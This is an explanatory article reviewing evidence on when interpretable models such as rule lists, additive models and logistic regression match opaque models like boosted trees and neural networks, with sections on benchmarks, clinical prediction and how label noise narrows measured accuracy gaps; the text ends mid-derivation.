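# Which task properties predict a small accuracy cost for interpretable models

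## What counts as an interpretable model, and how is its accuracy cost measured?

An interpretable model is a predictive model whose own calculations a person can read and follow. In machine learning, a program derives a rule for prediction from past examples. Each example pairs features (a borrower's age, debts and late payments, for instance) with an outcome (whether the borrower defaulted), and the finished model predicts the outcome for new cases. Some models are short enough to fit on an index card, but a deep neural network may have billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can follow its calculation from beginning to end.

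Whether interpretable models are less accurate than other models depends on the task. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reports that interpretable models predict which offenders will be rearrested about as well as standard machine-learning tools. Deep networks are much more accurate than interpretable models at recognising objects in photographs. Researchers trace the difference to four properties of a task: how much the outcome depends on chance, how the features combine, how many examples there are, and whether the data are tabular (rows and columns in which each column already has a meaning) or raw (pixels, sound samples, text). Comparing tasks on these properties first requires definitions of "interpretable" and "accuracy cost".

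### From a rule list to a deep network

A rule list is checked from top to bottom, and the first rule that fits gives the prediction. Rudin gives an example that the CORELS algorithm derived from Florida court records. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A decision tree instead sorts cases through branching questions, such as whether a person is under 25 and, if so, whether they have a prior arrest. Each path ends in a "leaf" that holds a prediction, and a sparse tree has few leaves.

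Point-scoring systems are common in medicine and criminal justice. One of Rudin's examples adds a point for two or more prior arrests and a point for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts a point for release at 40 or older. After the remaining items are counted, a total of 1 means a 50% risk of rearrest within three years, and a total of 3 means an 88% risk.

That is a special case of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For example, it might add a fixed amount of risk for each late payment and subtract a fixed amount for each year in the same job. Logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, turns the sum into a probability. A linear model is limited because every extra year of age must change the score by the same amount. An additive model, also called a GAM, replaces each weight with a curve, which an analyst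 can plot and read. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) illustrates the difference with the risk of reoffending, which in an additive model can fall with age and then level off. The explainable boosting machine is a widely used additive model that builds its curves from many small trees, working on one feature at a time, and can also include terms for a few chosen pairs of features.

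Those pairs matter because a plain additive model cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, as when a drug helps young patients but harms old ones. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives this as the reason why more complex models can beat additive ones. Boosted trees, one such model, add up hundreds of small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A lender's model might apply 500 of these corrections to one applicant's estimated risk, and although anyone can read a single tree, no one can read the sum. A deep network passes its inputs through many layers and learns its own intermediate features, for instance by detecting edges in pixels, then shapes in the edges, and finally a chair.

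### Three things called interpretability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers used the word "interpretability" without agreeing on its meaning. Under the strictest definition Lipton found, a model is interpretable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Whether a model meets this definition depends more on its size than on its type. A rule list with thousands of entries does not, and Lipton argued that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a very deep tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, accordingly limits the depth of its standard decision trees.

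A weaker requirement is that the model reason through named intermediate concepts. A network for bird photographs might first estimate "yellow throat" and "curved beak" and then predict the species from those alone. A person can check how the concepts lead to the species, but not how the pixels lead to the concepts. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as interpretable to a user if the user, given the same inputs in human terms, reaches the same results by their own reasoning. Using concepts reduces the number of possible inputs one would have to check to confirm this outright, from about 10<sup>30</sup> for a hundred black-or-white pixels to 1,024 for ten yes-or-no concepts. By this definition, interpretability depends on the user and comes in degrees.

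In work on large networks, "interpretable" often means only that a researcher can isolate a circuit. A circuit is the small part of the network that is enough to carry out one behaviour, such as closing a bracket opened on an earlier line of code. The rest of the network may stay opaque.

There is no reason to expect these kinds of interpretability to reduce accuracy equally, so a loss measured for one cannot be used as an estimate for another. A fully readable model must give up most of the forms it could otherwise take, while a concept layer restricts only the information that passes through one point. Finding a circuit in a trained network leaves its predictions unchanged, although training a network to have small circuits may well make it less accurate.

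Adding explanations to an opaque model afterwards does not reduce its accuracy, since the original model still makes the predictions, but the explanations may not be faithful to how it works. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main methods. LIME fits a small linear model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single case, SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the features, and saliency maps mark the parts of an image that influenced the result. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and that even close agreement proves little about the mechanism. For example, if age and criminal history correlate with race, an explanation based on race can reproduce the predictions of a model that never uses it.

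The label "linear" also doesn't guarantee that a model is interpretable. Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020), in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*, predicted a person's sex from a brain scan with a logistic regression on 1,024 principal components. A principal component is a weighted blend of all the original measurements, in this case the many thousands of points in a scan. The model is linear, but nobody can read it because each of its 1,024 weights applies to a quantity with no name. Lipton had already noted that a model is readable part by part only if each input is meaningful on its own.

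The choice of inputs can greatly change the apparent accuracy cost. Schulz and colleagues' regression came within a percentage point of a deep network at identifying sex from brain scans. In *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks*, a linear model identified sex correctly 88.4% of the time, against 99.5% for the deep network. That linear model used summary measures derived from the scans, which are closer to something an anatomist could discuss. The two studies used different test sets and processed the scans differently, so their figures are not exactly comparable. Still, someone who counts every linear model as interpretable would report a gap of one point on this task, while someone who insists on meaningful inputs might report eleven.

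### Measuring the gap

The accuracy gap is the performance of the best available model on a task minus that of the best interpretable model, both measured on the same test data (examples kept out of training). The gap cannot be negative, because the available models include the interpretable ones.

The apparent size of the accuracy cost depends on the scale used to report it. In Schulz and colleagues' comparison, the linear model was right 98.02% of the time and the deep network 98.93%, a gap of 0.91 percentage points. Put another way, the linear model made nearly twice as many errors, 198 per 10,000 scans against 107. Both descriptions are correct, so advocates on either side can choose the one that supports their case. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (96.8% to 99.1% for the linear model, 98.0% to 99.7% for the network), so some or all of the difference may be due to chance.

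The share of correct answers is a poor measure when one outcome is rare. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a model that never predicts fraud is right 99% of the time. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports both measures for a loan-default dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. Boosted trees were right 72.3% of the time with an AUC of 0.789, an eight-layer neural network 72.2% with 0.792, and logistic regression 73.1% with 0.801. An interpretable model that combines several small additive scores did best on both measures, with 73.8% and 0.806. Results varied by about two points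 from one test split to the next, so the order means little, and there is no accuracy gap on this dataset.

For numerical outcomes such as age or price, the usual measure is R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared prediction errors}}{\text{sum of squared deviations from the average}}$$

When Schulz and colleagues predicted age instead of sex, the linear model and the deep network both scored 0.61, on a scale where a model that always guesses the average scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1.

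Language models require a different scale because their basic score is a loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and a difference of 0.1 in loss means little to most readers. Researchers therefore convert the loss into the amount of training computation an ordinary model would need to reach it. If an interpretable model only matches an ordinary one trained with a tenth of the computation, its accuracy cost is a factor of ten. Such a factor can sound alarming even when the difference in loss between the two models is small.

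All these measures compare models on a fixed dataset, which Rudin objects to. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The team made larger gains by reading its models, finding mistakes in the records and rebuilding the features. A benchmark on fixed data leaves out this benefit of interpretable models. However, the benefit is hard to quantify, and the evidence for it here is one researcher's experience.

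### Where a gap comes from

Suppose a deep network beats a small decision tree by three points. It is tempting to conclude that the pattern is too complicated for a small tree. But three quantities feed into that number. Roughly, in points of error:

gap = what the simple class cannot express + what the search for a simple model missed − what the flexible model loses for want of data

Suppose the best possible small tree is five points less accurate than the best possible network. If the search finds a tree two points worse than the best one, and the network falls four points short of its own best because it has too few training examples, the observed gap is 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points. (Scarce data hurts small trees too, but usually less.) Only the five-point difference comes from the pattern being learned, so the observed gap would grow with more data and shrink with a better search.

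The search term deserves more attention than it usually gets. CART, the standard tree algorithm since 1984, is greedy: it picks the single question that helps most right now, then repeats the process in each branch. Take an outcome that is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. Neither switch predicts anything alone, so a greedy search sees no reason to ask about either, yet a tree with four leaves is right every time. Newer algorithms look for the best tree or rule list overall. The target that Rudin describes is

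$$\min_{f}\ \big(\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{size of } f\big)$$

where λ is the price of complexity. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule must remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. The problem is very hard in the worst case, but CORELS solved it exactly for the Florida data in under a minute, and Rudin and colleagues obtained a seven-leaf tree for the FICO data in 8.1 seconds. That tree is right about 72% of the time, level with the boosted trees. The same paper cites experiments in which CART rarely produced a tree close to the best of its size, even after many runs on resampled data. Any study that lets CART stand for all interpretable models is therefore likely to overstate the gap.

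Flexible models can be poorly fitted too, so a finding of no accuracy gap applies only to the models compared. Schulz and colleagues used brain scans to sort people into ten groups by age and sex and found no advantage for deep networks. *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* revisited ten-group classification and reported 58.2% accuracy for deep networks against 51.2% for the best standard method.

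### The Rashomon set

Why should a good simple model exist at all? The leading answer starts from the fact that one dataset often admits many good models. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give different accounts of one crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made it exact. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ and a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

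$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F},\theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the error on the training data and $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest such error. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that falls inside the set.

In a class of ten models with training errors of 20.0, 20.4, 20.9, 23, 26, 28, 31, 35, 40 and 46%, a margin of one point gives a Rashomon set of the three models at or below 21%, and the ratio is 3/10. With a margin of five points, the set holds four models and the ratio is 4/10. Both the set and the ratio depend on the margin the analyst chooses. Real classes are far larger, so even a small ratio can leave many good models. Breiman's example of choosing the best five of 30 predictors allows about 140,000 combinations. If 1,400 of them came within the margin, the ratio would be only 1%. For infinite classes,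 the ratio compares volumes instead of counts.

A covering argument links large Rashomon sets to interpretability. Suppose every complex model has a simple one close to it, as a deep tree often has a shallower tree that behaves almost the same. Then a Rashomon set wide enough to contain a whole neighbourhood of complex models must also contain a simple one. In a numerical example, Semenova and colleagues draw a smaller class at random from 100,000 models and ask how large it must be for its best member to rival the best of all 100,000 with 99% probability. If 1% of the full class is good, 526 models are enough. If only 0.1% is good, it takes 5,156. They call the example artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random, and the margin they use refers to error on all future data, which no one can observe. Under this theory, good simple models are likely to exist where the Rashomon set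 is large, but it gives no method for finding them.

### Breiman against Rudin

Breiman had drawn the opposite lesson about simplicity, writing in the same 2001 paper that "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". He supported this by comparing single CART trees with random forests, his own method, which combines the votes of many randomised trees. The forest cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4% on letter recognition, from 17.1% to 6.2% on handwritten digits, and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data. On diabetes data, the error fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%.

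Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but the claim is limited to structured data with meaningful features, where complex classifiers often perform no differently, to any significant degree, from much simpler ones. Rudin's 2025 essay adds that Breiman mistook the limits of CART for the limits of trees. This criticism is fair, because Breiman's table does not separate what a small tree cannot express from what CART failed to find, so it doesn't show how much of the nine points lost on letters a better search would have recovered. The essay also concedes that there may be fewer equally good models when the inputs determine the outcome, as when a photograph either contains a chair or does not. This largely removes letters and digits from the dispute. The remaining disagreement is about medical and financial data, where Breiman said simple models lose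 accuracy and Rudin says they usually do not.

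## How large is the gap on tabular data?

Hospitals and lenders keep much of their data in tables, so comparisons on tabular data can settle much of the disagreement between Breiman and Rudin. The results mostly favour Rudin. On a typical table, a well-fitted additive model comes within about 0.02 AUC of the best opaque model, and often matches it. On a few datasets, the opaque model does far better. Logistic regression, which many studies use to represent all interpretable models, tends to trail the best opaque model by more than an additive model does.

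### Additive models on benchmark datasets

In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They searched widely over each model's hyperparameters, the settings an analyst fixes before training, such as the number of trees or the smoothness of a curve. They judged the settings by cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. The study took 68,500 model runs, an average of about 245 per pairing of model and dataset, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain its result.

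Kruschel and colleagues concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This means only that interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate. Additive models could still be slightly less accurate on average, or much less accurate on one or two of the twenty datasets.

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compares models' average performance on ten datasets from fields including healthcare, criminal justice, finance and retail. The datasets have 500 to 250,000 rows and 6 to 57 features. Two versions of the explainable boosting machine shared the top places with boosted trees, and the four best additive methods had average AUCs within 0.2% of one another. However, each boosted tree was limited to three splits on the way to a prediction, so it could combine at most three features. Deeper trees might have outperformed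 the additive methods on some of the datasets.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites similar findings by Hand, published more than 15 years earlier, in which simple models often reached over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a well-known public collection of datasets. This percentage can make the gap in errors look a little smaller than it is. Suppose that always guessing the more common outcome is wrong 30% of the time and a complex model is wrong 10% of the time. A simple model with 90% of that improvement is wrong 12% of the time, so it makes 20% more errors than the complex model.

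The largest collection of comparisons comes from Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, who gathered 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on the same data, 430 datasets in all. To put different measures on one scale, they computed

$$\log\left(\frac{\text{error of the additive model}}{\text{error of the neural network}}\right)$$

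where the error is 1 − AUC, 1 − R-squared, or the root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical size of a miss. Zero is a tie, and a positive value favours the network. If an additive model typically misses a house price by 22,000 dollars and a network by 20,000, the value is log(1.1), or about 0.1. The 430 datasets scatter widely around zero, with no consistent winner. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more features, although that advantage narrowed over the years.

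This result supports additive models less strongly than it appears to, because the networks were small. Only 35% of the datasets came with enough detail to count a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Among those, the median network had 21 parameters outside its input layer. Of the networks whose depth was reported, 70% had a single hidden layer. The median dataset had 1,400 rows and seven features, which would have given a deep model little to learn from. In many of the papers, neither the additive model nor the network was the main focus. For 46% of the datasets, Doohan and colleagues could not tell which of the two the original researchers preferred, often because those researchers were promoting a third method. The review is good evidence that additive models keep up with small networks on small tables, but it provides little evidence about the best that a network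 can do.

### Two datasets with a large gap, and eight with a small one

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found that interpretable models were clearly less accurate than opaque ones. They needed the comparison only as a reference for testing explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME, so they had little reason to favour either kind of model. They trained four opaque models: a random forest, boosted trees, a neural network and a support vector machine, which separates two groups of cases with a curved boundary. They tuned each with a random search and repeated the whole procedure on 20 different splits of the data. The reference models were an additive model built from splines (smooth curves joined from short pieces) and a linear model on the raw features.

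Eight of their datasets are classification tasks, with 270 to 5,404 rows each, on subjects including heart disease, spam email and wine quality. The average AUC was 0.917 for the opaque models, 0.900 for the additive model and 0.883 for the linear model. Given 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the opaque models would rank the negative case higher in 83 pairs, the additive model in 100 and the linear model in 117. If the linear model were the only interpretable model tested, the gap would be 3.4 points, twice the 1.7 points between the additive model and the opaque ones.

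The accuracy gap compares the best model of each kind, so these two figures only approximate it. The 0.917 is an average over four opaque models. Using the best of the four on each dataset would give a score at least as high, so the gap could be wider, but not narrower. An explainable boosting machine with terms for pairs of features, which the additive model lacked, might have narrowed it. The 95% intervals do not overlap (0.913 to 0.921 against 0.896 to 0.904), but they reflect only random variation in how the data were split. Selbæk and Hammer warn that results vary much more from one dataset to another, and eight datasets are not many.

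Their choice of data also affects the difference between the linear and the additive model. They looked for tables with many continuous features and dropped any in which more than 60% of the columns were binary, including a credit dataset. An additive model has no advantage over a linear one on a binary column, because its curve has just two points and a straight line fits them equally well. The difference would probably be smaller on tables full of binary columns, which are common in medicine and lending.

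The gap is far larger on some datasets. *NODE-GAM* (2021) tested additive models on six datasets with more than 500,000 rows each. On two of them, Higgs and Year, a full neural network called NODE beat every additive model by a wide margin, even those with terms for pairs of features. The Higgs task is to detect a particle in simulated collisions, and the Year task is to predict a song's release year from measurements of its sound. The paper says the gap may be because the outcome in both datasets depends on three or more features acting together. Both datasets also consist of instrument-like measurements, so they are closer to raw data than a table of ages and incomes is.

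In the same experiment, NODE-GAM, which trains an additive model the way a neural network is trained, beat the explainable boosting machine by up to 7.3% on Higgs when both used pairs of features. The two produce models of the same readable form, so most of that difference must come from how well each method fits its curves. An analyst who had tried only the explainable boosting machine would have wrongly attributed this difference to interpretability.

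### Predictions about patients

In medical research, the interpretable model in these comparisons is usually logistic regression. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression* (Christodoulou et al., 2019) collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies and sorted them by risk of bias. A comparison was at high risk if, for example, its validation was flawed or the two models received different predictors. In the 145 comparisons at low risk, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the other 137, machine learning's AUC was higher by an average of 0.34 on the logit scale. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, that difference would put machine learning at about 0.81.

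The estimate of zero has a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.18 on the same scale, so if logistic regression scores 0.75, the other models could average from about 0.71 to 0.78. That range includes a true gap of two points, like the one Selbæk and Hammer found. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the review covered only AUC. Of the 71 studies, 56 did not report calibration, which is whether the predicted risks match what happens. For example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should have the event. A model can rank patients well, and so have a high AUC, while estimating every patient's risk at twice its true value.

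Bias can also run the other way. A study may find no gap only because its opaque models were badly made. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2022) examined 152 models from 62 cancer papers published in 2019. The papers reported how hyperparameters were tuned for only 21% of the models. The more flexible models also had fewer events, such as deaths, per candidate predictor. The median was 8 for regression models, 3.4 for single methods such as trees and neural networks, and 1.7 for ensembles such as random forests. A random forest with fewer than two events per predictor is likely to fit noise in the sample. For 29% of the models, the developers had also cut continuous measurements into categories before training, for instance by replacing a patient's age with "over 60", which discards detail that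 any model could have used.

More recent studies tune more thoroughly and use better opaque models. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, tested TabPFN on twelve yes-or-no tasks, most of them about cancer, with 788 to 139,528 patients and 15 to 1,877 variables. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model. The network was pre-trained on very many synthetic tables and predicts on a new table without training on it from scratch. The study compared it with twelve established methods, including boosted trees, random forests, a small neural network, single decision trees and logistic regression. TabPFN beat the best of the twelve on two tasks and lost on ten, but most differences were within 0.02 AUC. At the median, TabPFN took 5.5 times as long to run as the best established model.

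The comparison put TabPFN at a disadvantage in one respect, because on each task it was compared with whichever of the twelve other models had the highest AUC, and the highest of twelve scores is likely to include some good luck. The uncertainty intervals came from resampling the training data while keeping a single fixed test set, so they leave out chance differences in which patients were in the test set. Of the 21 earlier clinical studies that Shaktah and colleagues list, seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured an established method, and seven found that the better choice depended on the task.

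These results don't directly measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model, because the established methods that came first were opaque too. Some form of boosted trees won eleven of the twelve tasks, and a random forest won the other. Logistic regression and the single decision tree never won. Logistic regression may have done worse because Shaktah and colleagues replaced every missing numerical value with −9. A tree can separate those patients with a single split at zero and treat them as their own group, but a linear model multiplies −9 by the column's weight, as if a tumour of unrecorded size measured −9 mm. An analyst building a logistic regression for a clinic would be unlikely to fill in missing values this way, so the benchmark may understate how well an interpretable model can do on these data. The benchmark also didn't include an additive model.

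Boosted trees were also among the strongest opaque models in two other clinical benchmarks. In *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, which used eight hospital datasets, TabPFN and the boosted-tree program CatBoost did best. Most of the other deep networks designed for tables were erratic and sometimes scored below simple baselines. *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability* found that boosted trees were often the strongest or steadiest choice in emergency and critical care, though foundation models were catching up quickly. On clinical tables, beating a deep network is therefore often weaker evidence for an interpretable model than beating boosted trees.

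### Life outcomes, rearrest and loans

Such comparisons are often suspect because the researchers may have put more effort into the model they preferred. The Fragile Families Challenge largely removed that problem by opening the task to everyone. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected from a child's birth to age nine (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship, and the organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

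The best entries reached an R-squared of about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers' benchmark, a regression on four variables picked by a social scientist, was only slightly less accurate. Since a four-variable regression is a very basic interpretable model, a better one might have narrowed the gap further. However, an interpretable model can nearly match the best entry and still predict poorly. With an R-squared of about 0.05, even the best entry explained almost nothing about which families would be evicted.

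The results for predicting rearrest are similar. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) used the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. A logistic regression with just two features, age and number of previous convictions, was right about 67% of the time. A support vector machine with seven features and COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use, were each right about 65% of the time. The study did not include boosted trees, which would have been a harder comparison, but the result fits with Rudin's report that standard machine-learning tools do no better than short rule lists on this kind of data.

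The evidence is more divided in lending. On the FICO loan data, an interpretable model did at least as well as boosted trees and a neural network. But *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) presents a trade-off as normal for banks: logistic regression is readable but may predict less well, and tree ensembles became popular because they predict better. The two positions can be reconciled, because the interpretable model that did well on the FICO data combined several small additive scores, whereas the banks' complaint is about ordinary logistic regression. The credit-scoring paper's remedy is a model that adds curves and simple rules, so it also treats the shortfall as a weakness of logistic regression that another readable model might fix.

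### What tabular foundation models have changed

The accuracy gap can grow even if interpretable models get no worse, because the best available model keeps improving. Boosted trees were the leading method for tabular data for about 20 years. In 2025, *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* reported that a network called TabPFN outperformed all previous methods "by a wide margin" on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. On classification, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than an ensemble of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours.

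The size of the margin depends on the scale. Shaktah and colleagues report the improvement as roughly 0.13 to 0.19 in normalised AUC, which rescales the results on each dataset so that the worst method scores 0 and the best scores 1. If the methods on a dataset range from an AUC of 0.80 to 0.84, a normalised lead of 0.15 is an actual lead of 0.006, which is small next to the two-point differences in the clinical benchmark. The same normalised lead would be a larger difference in AUC on a dataset where the methods are further apart.

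Rankings raise a similar difficulty. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a public leaderboard of 16 models on 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each dataset is a match between every two models, and the more accurate one wins. A lead of Δ points means that the leader should win a share of matches equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% of matches and a lead of 400 to 91%, or ten wins for each loss. The size of a win does not count. Imagine that model A beats model B by 0.001 of AUC on ten datasets and loses by 0.05 on an eleventh. A would be about 400 points ahead, although B has the higher average AUC. A large Elo lead shows that a model is reliably better, and the lead may still be too small for a doctor or a bank to notice.

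Erickson and colleagues tuned each model more thoroughly than most studies do. Where they could, they agreed on the range of settings to search with the model's developers. They then tried up to 200 random settings and tested both the best single setting and a weighted combination of many. CatBoost came first with ordinary tuning but fell to fourth after combining, behind two neural networks and another boosted-tree program. None of these four models is readable. Foundation models were strongest on the smaller datasets, and TabPFN led clearly on the 33 that had no more than 10,000 training rows and 500 features. A mixture of all 16 models beat each one individually, so even the best single model is not quite the right ceiling for the accuracy gap as defined here.

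Foundation models have since spread to larger tables. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* describes results from TabBench V2, a benchmark of 189 classification tasks with between 100 and 150,000 rows. The newest foundation models won about 83% of the time. Boosted trees still tended to lead on yes-or-no tasks with more than 44,000 rows, and on smaller tables with many categorical features (such as occupation or postcode). That may explain part of TabPFN's poor record in the clinical benchmark, where every task had a yes-or-no outcome and some had very many patients. According to the same post, the sensible advice as recently as December 2025 was to use foundation models only on very small datasets.

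These results don't show that the accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models has grown by a comparable amount. TabBench V2 compares foundation models, boosted trees and neural networks with one another and includes no logistic regression, and an 83% win rate, like an Elo rating, doesn't measure how large the differences in accuracy are. TabArena includes and tunes both the explainable boosting machine and a linear model, so it is one of the few large benchmarks on which someone could measure the gap against current opaque models. The differences in AUC on each dataset would be more useful for this than the ranking.

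Interpretable models are also improving. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2026) accept that additive networks often predict less well than unrestricted ones. They propose a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that lets an analyst read off each feature's separate effect, and they report that it predicts as well as opaque models. But the network also learns complicated interactions, which a plot of one feature's effect does not show. It would not meet a strict definition of interpretability, so it is hard to say whether it closes the gap or relies on a looser definition.

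### Which datasets get into the comparisons

A typical gap is an average over the datasets researchers happen to use, many of which represent real problems poorly. Erickson and colleagues checked 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. They removed duplicates, tables with fewer than 500 training rows, data with quality or licence problems, tables derived from images, and tables whose outcome came from a formula rather than observation. In one earlier benchmark, 13 of 196 datasets met their criteria, and in another, 1 of 11 did. They also found versions of the same dataset that shared a name but had different features or a different outcome to predict, so scores from different papers often cannot be compared.

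Rejecting these datasets has an uncertain effect on the accuracy gap, because they would pull it in both directions. Tables derived from images, such as the letters and digits in Breiman's comparison, tend to favour opaque models. So do tables whose outcome is computed from a formula, because the outcome contains no randomness and a flexible model has more to find. Very small tables tend to favour simple models. A benchmark heavy in the first two kinds will overstate the gap for ordinary business or medical records, and a benchmark of tiny tables will understate it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is the widest test of interpretable models so far, but even its 216 datasets would not remove this bias if the same kinds of table recur among them.

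Most of the studies also split their data at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. Erickson and colleagues left out any dataset for which a random split would be inappropriate. In practice, a lender's model has to predict outcomes for next year's applicants from last year's, and a hospital may buy a model trained on another hospital's patients. An opaque model's lead of one or two points could shrink in these settings if part of it depends on patterns peculiar to the training data, or grow if the extra patterns it finds are real and lasting. The estimate of a gap between zero and two points therefore applies to tables of a few hundred to a few hundred thousand rows whose future cases resemble their past ones.

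## Why does noise shrink the gap?

Most of the tabular datasets on which interpretable models are about as accurate as opaque ones record what happened to people, such as whether they repaid a loan, fell ill or went back to prison. Chance strongly affects all of these outcomes. A borrower with a perfect record can lose their job a month after signing, and the lender could not have predicted that from its files. Outcome noise is the randomness that remains when all the inputs are known. Two other problems can look much the same in a dataset. Label error is a wrongly recorded outcome, such as a repaid loan that a clerk entered as a default. Input noise is random error in the features, such as a blood-pressure reading from a faulty cuff.

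Noise narrows the accuracy gap in two ways. It shrinks differences in measured accuracy, even when the models themselves don't change. It also makes flexible models harder to fit on a limited sample, which reduces their advantage. The first effect follows from a few lines of algebra, while a mix of proofs and experiments supports the second.

### What flipped labels do to a score

Suppose a model agrees with the correct label in a share *a* of cases, and a random process then flips each label with probability ρ, whatever the model predicted. The model now scores a point in two situations: it was right and the label stayed the same, or it was wrong and the label flipped. So

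$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-\rho) + (1-a)\rho = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,a$$

If a fraction ρ of binary test labels is flipped at random, a model with true accuracy a scores ρ + (1 − 2ρ)a on average. The first ρ is the same for every model, so the gap between two models on the same test shrinks to 1 − 2ρ times its original size. If one label in five is flipped, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 77% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, so the gap falls from five points to three. The weaker model makes twice as many errors as the stronger one on the correct labels (10% against 5%), but appears to make only 13% more on the noisy ones (26% against 23%).

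A smaller gap is also harder to detect. The two models still disagree on the same cases, but their scores are closer, so an analyst needs nearly three times as many test cases to tell them apart. Some ties in clinical studies may be real differences that noise made too small to detect.

AUC behaves the same way when positive and negative cases are equally common. *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (Boner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that random label flips multiply a single feature's AUC by 1 − 2ρ and add a constant, which is close to ρ in a large sample. The result also applies to a model's score, which can be treated as a single feature. If a fifth of the labels flip, AUCs of 0.90 and 0.85 become 0.74 and 0.71.

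For numerical outcomes, noise shrinks the gap in typical error but not the gap in squared error. Suppose one model's typical error in estimating what a house is worth is 10,000 dollars and a simpler model's is 20,000, and that haggling then moves each sale price at random by a typical 40,000. Because squared errors add, the typical errors in predicting sale price become about 41,200 and 44,700 dollars, and the gap falls from 10,000 to 3,500. The gap in R-squared shrinks too, since prices now vary more in total. The simpler model is no better at estimating a house's true worth than before, and its extra error only looks small because both models now have a large error that no model can avoid.

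The algebra also assumes that labels flip equally often for every kind of case. If they don't, the size of the gap depends on the noise in the cases where the two models disagree. Suppose a network outperforms a scorecard only because it recognises one rare disease, which always produces the same combination of test results. Randomness in other patients' outcomes would not reduce that advantage.

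### Noise as a price on complexity

Noise in the training labels changes which model comes out best. The programs that search for optimal trees minimise the error plus a price λ for each leaf. On noisy labels the error L(f) of a model f becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L(f), so with R(f) for the number of leaves the program minimises, on average over the noise,

$$\rho + (1-2\rho)\,L(f) + \lambda R(f)$$

The first ρ is the same for every model and makes no difference to the choice. Dividing the rest by 1 − 2ρ gives

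$$L(f) + \frac{\lambda}{1-2\rho}\,R(f)$$

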